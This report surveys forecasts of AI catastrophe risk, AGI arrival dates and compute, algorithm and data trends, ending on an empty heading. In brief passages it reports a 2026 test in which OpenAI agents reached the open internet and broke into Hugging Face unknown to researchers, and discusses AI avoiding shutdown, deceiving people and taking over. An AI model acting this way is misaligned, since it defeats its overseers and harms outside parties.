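In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. Over several stages, 169 superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) reported "minimal convergence", with the widest disagreement over AI. The median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100, compared with about 2% for the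 median superforecaster. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the AI experts' median was 3%.

Some of this gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project from April and May 2023 that looked more closely at the disagreement. In it, 11 experts worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. A catastrophe meant extinction or an almost permanent collapse, such as one that kept the population below a million for a million years. The institute had wanted to include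 permanent dystopia but couldn't find a definition that forecasters could judge clearly.

Participants then searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the other group would be reassured if they did not. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

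Neither group moved far towards the other. But their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major population decline and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. This suggests that many of the sceptics thought AI could do great harm eventually, but doubted that it would destroy humanity this century.

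Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute's current panel answered the tournament's question about mass deaths. It also gave forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
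|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 but about twice theirs in 2026. The two studies used different groups of experts, so the narrower gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was ten times higher in 2026 than in 2022, even though much less time remained.

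### Why the estimates are so far apart

The argument for a high estimate begins with the fact that developers train an AI model until it behaves well enough, but can't reliably inspect the goals it has acquired. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI will surpass human level and that its goals will diverge from those its developers intended. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their case along with those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. Bengio is most worried about systems that act on their own. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

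During a test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to reach the open internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. The incident shows that AI agents can cause harm their developers didn't intend, but it is weak evidence that a future system could kill everyone.

Sceptics doubt several steps in the argument. LeCun holds that a machine won't want to preserve itself unless someone builds in that desire. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some AI systems can improve parts of themselves, but argues that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Others argue that killing everyone would be physically difficult. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger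 the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that one mistake can ruin the process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies in the same article that a much smarter AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work.

Disagreements about each step can compound into very different totals. Suppose a catastrophe requires that developers build AI far more capable than people, that it has harmful goals, that nobody corrects it in time, and that it then overcomes human resistance. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 41% overall, while someone who gives each step 30% gets less than 1%. But multiplying the chances this way can produce misleadingly low totals if it leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make weapons.

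Some experts may give low estimates because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the arguments, so this doesn't show that learning them makes people worried.

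### Are the numbers worth anything?

No one can check these probabilities against a record of similar events. Hinton said "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, though he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News article that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong.

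The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by then, and found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' record on politics and economics is therefore little reason to prefer their low estimates, and no comparable record favours the worried experts.

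Agreement between sources can also mislead when one source draws on another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researcher survey's question to 241 AI models, and the typical answer was about 10%. The models were probably trained on the published surveys, so their answers add no independent evidence.

Still, people must decide how to regulate AI and how much to spend on safety before better evidence exists. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if the probability were close to zero, which is also an estimate. Even the superforecasters' 0.1% probability by 2030, multiplied by 830 million deaths, gives an expected loss of at least 830,000 lives. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious threats without first agreeing on their probability. A precise number matters little if the same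 precaution makes sense at 1% and at 20%, but it matters more when the precaution is very costly, such as a long halt to AI development.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker can't tell from a probability alone whether a particular action would change it. Conditional forecasts, such as the panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress, are more useful for this.

### Why speed matters

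The panel forecast that the risk would be about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2030, and about five times as high by 2050 and 2100. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

Developers also need time to test and correct their systems. Suppose it takes six months to find and fix a dangerous flaw. If a new generation of AI arrives every two years, developers can fix the flaw before they build the next one. If a new generation arrives every two months, three more will have arrived by the time the fix is ready, and a fix that works on the first may fail on the fourth. This is why a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months, worries safety researchers more than a slow one.

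Rapid progress could also mean fewer warnings. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity. But the median expert's answers imply only about a 15% chance, by 2031, of a disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If AI surpassed the best humans by 2030, it might well do so before any disaster of that size, although rapid progress would presumably also make early disasters more likely.

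The panel's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, however, because AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable in 2030. It would be more dangerous than an assistant even if it had taken a century to develop. Moving slowly also has drawbacks, since advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. When AI Impacts asked the researchers in the 2024 survey which global pace of development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, about 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

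## When do experts expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

How long governments and developers have to prepare depends on when AGI arrives. Experts' dates range from the present to the next century, partly because they answered different questions at different times. Much disagreement remains even after accounting for these differences.

### What each group expects

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In its first survey, in 2016, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In 2022, 738 respondents put that date at 2059. ChatGPT came out a few months later. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers nearly identical questions. The HLMI date fell to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour fell from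 2164 to 2116.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a fourth survey, from December 2024. According to Portfolio, the expected dates moved earlier again, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. Researchers expected HLMI in 18 years, compared with 45 years in 2016. The results came out 21 months later, in September 2026, and the answers predate the AI agents that have since changed many people's minds.

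The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and got a later date. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The later date is surprising because the institute's AGI, unlike HLMI, doesn't have to do physical work. One possible reason is that the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect less of AI than the people who build it. Another is that the institute's AGI must be on sale.

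Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. The question has attracted nearly 2,000 forecasts, but its definition of AGI is awkward. It requires some skill with robots, which could delay the date even if AI could already do every office job. It also doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote work.

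The newest figures come from a small online poll that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the answers of the 103 AI researchers polled. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, the exact percentages mean little, but about two thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

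Company leaders have generally given the earliest dates. In early 2025, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. By September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive were saying that AGI had arrived.

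Ege Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. He also co-wrote one of the main papers on explosive growth, so someone can expect enormous change without expecting it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast a timescale of decades, but for changes in the economy rather than for what AI can do in a laboratory. Some doubters have changed their minds. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

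| Source | Date of answers | Respondents | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2059 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
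| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| 80,000 Hours, on Metaculus | February 2026 | Website's forecasters | AGI, including robotic skills | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI on sale, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI on sale, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
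| Playtech, on Cybernews' poll | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |

### How opinion swung in 2025 and 2026

Expected timelines to AGI shortened in early 2025, lengthened later that year, and shortened again in 2026. The first change followed the release of OpenAI's o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer. They could do many things that earlier models had failed at badly. Developers had trained them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work. There was a precedent, since training models to follow instructions had made them better at almost everything users asked for. A widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, then described AI taking over AI research within two years.

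By late 2025 the hope had faded. 80,000 Hours explains that the new models were much better at mathematics and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Analysts had concluded that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Giving a model a minute to think instead of none is feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every question 100 minutes. Training was not an easy alternative either. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word. AI was also changing most workplaces far less than its demonstrations had suggested. Over the year, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

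The mood changed again within weeks, when programmers found at the end of 2025 that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to work on substantial projects alone. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found no sign that developers had solved any of the problems that sceptics thought were blocking progress. More data and compute had simply made mistakes rarer. Fewer mistakes can matter a great deal in a long task. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of such jobs, while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%.

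More evidence followed in 2026. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before mid-2024. Wiblin also concluded that extra thinking time had contributed less than analysts believed, which weakened one of the previous year's reasons for pessimism.

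The sharpest revisions came in November 2026, after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Paul Christiano said that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short timelines as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

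Some of this may not reflect new information. Zvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees that the dates should be earlier but argues that many people were reacting late to things AI companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel looks much steadier. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But the two surveys fell on either side of the late-2025 slump, so they would not show a fall and recovery in between. Both also came before November's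 revisions.

### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, which shows how much a forecast can depend on the milestone being forecast. The survey assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people.

Confusion between feasibility and adoption may explain part of the gap. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may also have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do every task better. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation group first gave dates for several occupations, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

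The two dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. The respondents therefore disagreed less about how early automation might come than about how long it might take if progress was slow. In the 2024 survey, the 50% dates were still 56 years apart, and the survey report does not fully explain the gap.

In its reanalysis of the 2023 results, AI Impacts recommended combining the answers to both questions into a single forecast, though it was only moderately confident that this was an improvement. The combined date would fall between 2047 and 2116. The 2047 date that newspapers reported therefore depends on which question is treated as the main one.

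Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the target stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some researchers for the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others for the probability that HLMI would exist after a fixed number of years. Both formats ask how that probability rises over time, so in principle the answers should agree, but answers in the second format tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

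That is about as large as the fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The fall was probably not a framing effect, since the questions in the two surveys were almost the same. Surveys are therefore more reliable for measuring how opinion has changed than for estimating the year HLMI will arrive.

The researchers' answers about AI research are especially hard to reconcile with their forecast for HLMI. In 2023 that forecast put the chance of HLMI by the early 2030s at 25%, but the median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, as 80,000 Hours points out. Any machine that can do every task can do AI research, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Different respondents answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar. Many of the researchers had probably never worked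 out a consistent view.

### Who answers, and what they can see

Forecasts differ widely even between groups that used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of especially successful forecasters, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of the gap is probably because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time studying AI. This may have made them better informed, but people who choose to study AI are also more likely to have already thought it important. Metaculus has the same problem, because its forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

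The researcher surveys draw on a much broader group, but only 15% of the people invited replied in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the others would have answered. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

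The surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which may also make the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI's abilities than those at the companies. The sample is small, but it includes researchers from both groups, including some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Berkeley and Princeton.

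Staff at AI companies can use models that the public hasn't seen, and they know which research methods are working. Academics may be judging the field by systems that the companies have already surpassed. But the companies' leaders need to raise money, and predicting that AGI is near helps them raise it. Even sincere leaders are a biased sample, because people who think AGI is far away rarely start companies to build it.

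Ignoring what the leaders say for this reason would be a mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks progress will probably be slower than they expect, but perhaps by only a few years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that the leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little progress.

Outside inspectors could narrow the knowledge gap between AI companies and everyone else. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before METR published its November report. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed by the findings, said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and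 quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones.

### Disagreement that better definitions wouldn't remove

Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially even when they share definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This is a judgement based on a review of the field, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a similar pattern. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of its experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%, although all of them answered the same questions with the same definitions.

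Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to disputes over capability, diffusion and takeoff. The capability dispute is about whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up present methods or will need a different approach. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Researchers who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily expect a long wait. Of those polled, 66% said that AGI existed already or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held that view while also thinking AGI required a breakthrough.

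Continual learning may be one ability that AI still needs to reach AGI. A new employee improves over the first few months in a job, whereas today's models soon stop improving at it. Those who think continual learning is essential expect AGI to take longer. Others point out that AI agents became useful at the end of 2025 without any visible progress on it. A related question is whether skill at well-specified work, such as programming, will lead to skill at work with vague goals and no clear test of success.

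The Forecasting Research Institute's experts appear to doubt that AGI will quickly follow once AI is skilled at software work. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, about twenty years before their date for AGI. The superforecasters expected that level of software skill by 2028, but AGI not until 2047.

Near-term AI test scores may not settle the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted 2025's AI test scores about equally well. Lifland and Erdil could therefore agree on next year's scores and still put AGI decades apart, because they differ on what high scores imply about real work.

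The diffusion dispute is about how quickly AI spreads through the economy once it exists. It affects forecasts for targets that involve adoption, or that respondents wrongly take to involve it, but it shouldn't affect forecasts of what AI can do. Slow diffusion could also delay AGI itself by limiting the money available for research. 80,000 Hours argues that if spending keeps growing at its current rate, AI will already use a very large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical workers by about 2032. The next model might then cost $1 trillion or more to train, and investors would be reluctant to pay for it unless businesses were already using AI on a huge scale.

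Takeoff concerns how quickly AI's abilities grow once AI does much of the research. This speed-up may begin before AGI arrives, so it can change the date of AGI as well as what comes afterwards. Suppose AGI is nine years away at the present pace. If AI triples the pace after three years, the remaining six years of work take two, and AGI arrives in five years.

People disagree about how likely such a speed-up is. In forecasts cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts on AI forecasting gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, while superforecasters gave it 8%. Doubters argue that programming is only part of AI research, and that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company might need a lot of AI help just to maintain its pace. Responding to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's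 research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

The researchers in the 2023 survey were more open to a fast takeoff than their dates suggest. They gave about a 50% chance that, once machines could do every task, there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If that happened, machines probably wouldn't need another 69 years to become able to do every job.

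## How much of AI progress comes from compute, algorithms and data?

AI developers improve their models by using more computing power, finding better algorithms, and collecting or creating better training data. Forecasters need to know how much each has contributed, because these inputs may not all keep improving at the same pace. If progress has come mostly from computing power, it should slow when companies can no longer afford to add more. If it has come mostly from better algorithms, a company with fewer chips could catch up, and AI that does research could speed up progress a great deal.

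### Scaling laws

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, write working code and solve problems, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training.

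A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more resources. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from the limited size of the model and its dataset. Enlarging the model shrinks only the N term, so a developer who does this without adding data soon gains little.

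A second rule gives the cost of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust that parameter then takes about four more operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula puts its loss at 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training would take 100 times as much compute, and the loss would be about 1.81. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes only about half of the loss above 1.69, the minimum the formula allows. Cutting compute likewise raises the loss only slowly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues on these grounds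 that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose relatively little ground.

The formula also helps developers decide how to use a fixed amount of compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. The formula implies that a smaller model trained on more data could have reached the same loss with less than a third of the compute. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula's constants in 2024, and their version implies that the smaller model would have needed about half the compute. Under both estimates, developers had been making their models too large for their data, and they saved a lot of compute when they stopped.

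But a scaling law predicts only a model's loss, not the abilities that customers pay for. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because the text is different. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

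The differences look tiny. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the model that excelled at mathematics gave it about 47%. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. One likely reason is that most tokens are easy to predict, so a model that gets slightly better on average may have become much better at the few tokens that matter most, such as the next step in a proof.

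### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, from trends over roughly the past decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Cutting the need to a third is worth as much as tripling the number of chips, so effective compute grows by

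1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

They round this down to 10, which they call a conservative estimate. They also cite a higher figure for algorithms, about sixfold a year, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). With that figure, the growth is

1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5 times a year

Over five years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by about 180,000 and the higher rate by about 5.8 million. Because the factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare by counting how many times a year each one doubles effective compute.

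| | Doublings a year, algorithms at 3 times | Doublings a year, algorithms at 6 times |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| More spending | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Better algorithms | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Share from algorithms | 45% | 58% |

Physical compute contributes slightly more than algorithms under the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, but under the higher estimate algorithms contribute more than everything else combined. The choice between the two estimates depends on how researchers measure algorithmic progress.

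### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to fix a target and track the compute needed to reach it each year. Researchers have done this with AlexNet, the best image-recognition program of 2012. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about three each year.

A newer example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements cut the record from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. That is a 33-fold speedup, or roughly five- to sevenfold a year. The average improvement was about 4%, which fits Genewein and colleagues' view that most efficiency gains come from many small changes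 rather than breakthroughs. However, the volunteers are tuning one small model for one kind of machine, and some of their tricks may not work on a large model.

Another method is to compare many models statistically. For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 test results from models built between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for time, which captures how much better a model does than an older one with the same resources. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The uncertainty was large, with halving times from five to 14 months, or reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in language models over that period.

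*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to cover both old and new models, so Ho and colleagues used models tested on several benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. They could then estimate how much less compute a model needed each year to reach a given point on that scale.

The two studies measure different things, which probably explains part of the gap between threefold and sixfold. One uses test scores, which reflect everything a developer does to a model, including reinforcement learning, while the other uses pretraining loss, which leaves out post-training. Both also have to estimate how much compute companies used, since companies seldom publish this.

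A more basic problem is that the answer depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from a small model one at a time to see how much worse it became. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published work still left the total below 100-fold.

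Most of the unexplained gain appeared only in large models. The biggest contribution came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, but the exact figure is uncertain because those models are far larger than the ones they tested.

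This result makes effective-compute calculations less reliable, because they treat hardware and algorithms as independent. If a new method saves half the compute in a small model and 95% in a huge one, a company gets the full benefit only by building the huge one. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress would then disappear if spending stopped growing. The result also implies that, for people who train small models, algorithms have improved much more slowly than the headline rate.

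Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate the resources needed for an improvement, counting both the compute for experiments and people's time. The Decoder reports that interviews with two of the most active contributors suggested each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A training run in the speedrun takes minutes, but an AI company may need thousands of chips for weeks to detect a gain that appears only at scale.

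Companies therefore can't put all their chips into training the next model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a 2025 estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, which left about half for training and experiments. Pachocki thinks some discoveries may need less experimentation, since researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If so, AI researchers might find many of them quickly.

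### Data

Scaling laws include the amount of data but not its quality. The formula gives the same loss for a trillion tokens of textbooks as for a trillion tokens of spam, because researchers fit its constants to the kind of text they used. A model can learn more from each token of better text.

In 2023, Microsoft researchers built phi-1, a programming model with only 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on about 7 billion tokens of carefully selected code and of textbook-style material, some of which GPT-3.5 generated. Phi-1 solved about half the problems on a standard programming test, roughly as many as GPT-3.5. But it could do little except write short programs in one language, so its developers gained efficiency partly by giving up breadth.

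Synthetic data is text that AI writes for training. Mistakes in it can build up if nobody checks them, so it works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if developers run out of good human text, their models could learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world.

Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, each with a task, the tools for doing it, and a way of scoring the result. An environment for programming might contain a broken program and tests that check whether the model has fixed it. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. Developers can therefore use compute to create new training data, but they first have to build the environments.

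The tasks a model is trained on seem to affect where it improves. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up at about the time developers released the first reasoning models, began to use more reinforcement learning, and gave models more compute to work through each problem. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers had not been training them for such conditions. This is only one test, but it suggests that part of the recent progress came from which tasks developers chose to train models on.

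Competitors can copy data more easily than they can obtain chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Followers can train on their rivals' outputs, or use the same environments and specialised datasets for less than they originally cost. They also benefit in other ways, such as knowing which efficiency improvements have worked, so data accounts for only part of the difference between the two figures.

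Studies of algorithmic progress usually count better data as better algorithms. Researchers measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that compute (and sometimes the amount of data) explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer replaces low-quality web pages with better text and needs only a third as much compute to reach the same test score. A study would record a threefold improvement in algorithms, even though the training code did not change. Economists have the same difficulty with productivity, which they measure as the growth that additional workers and machines don't explain.

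Whether a gain comes from data or algorithms matters because the two have different effects. A more efficient training method helps a model with nearly everything, while a training environment for repairing software helps mainly with software. Many AI tests consist of mathematics and programming problems, for which environments are easy to build, so a sixfold yearly gain on those tests may overstate progress at running a business or managing people. Synthetic data also makes efficiency harder to measure. If a large model uses a lot of compute to generate training data for a small one, the small model will look more efficient than it is unless we include the large model's compute.

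### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

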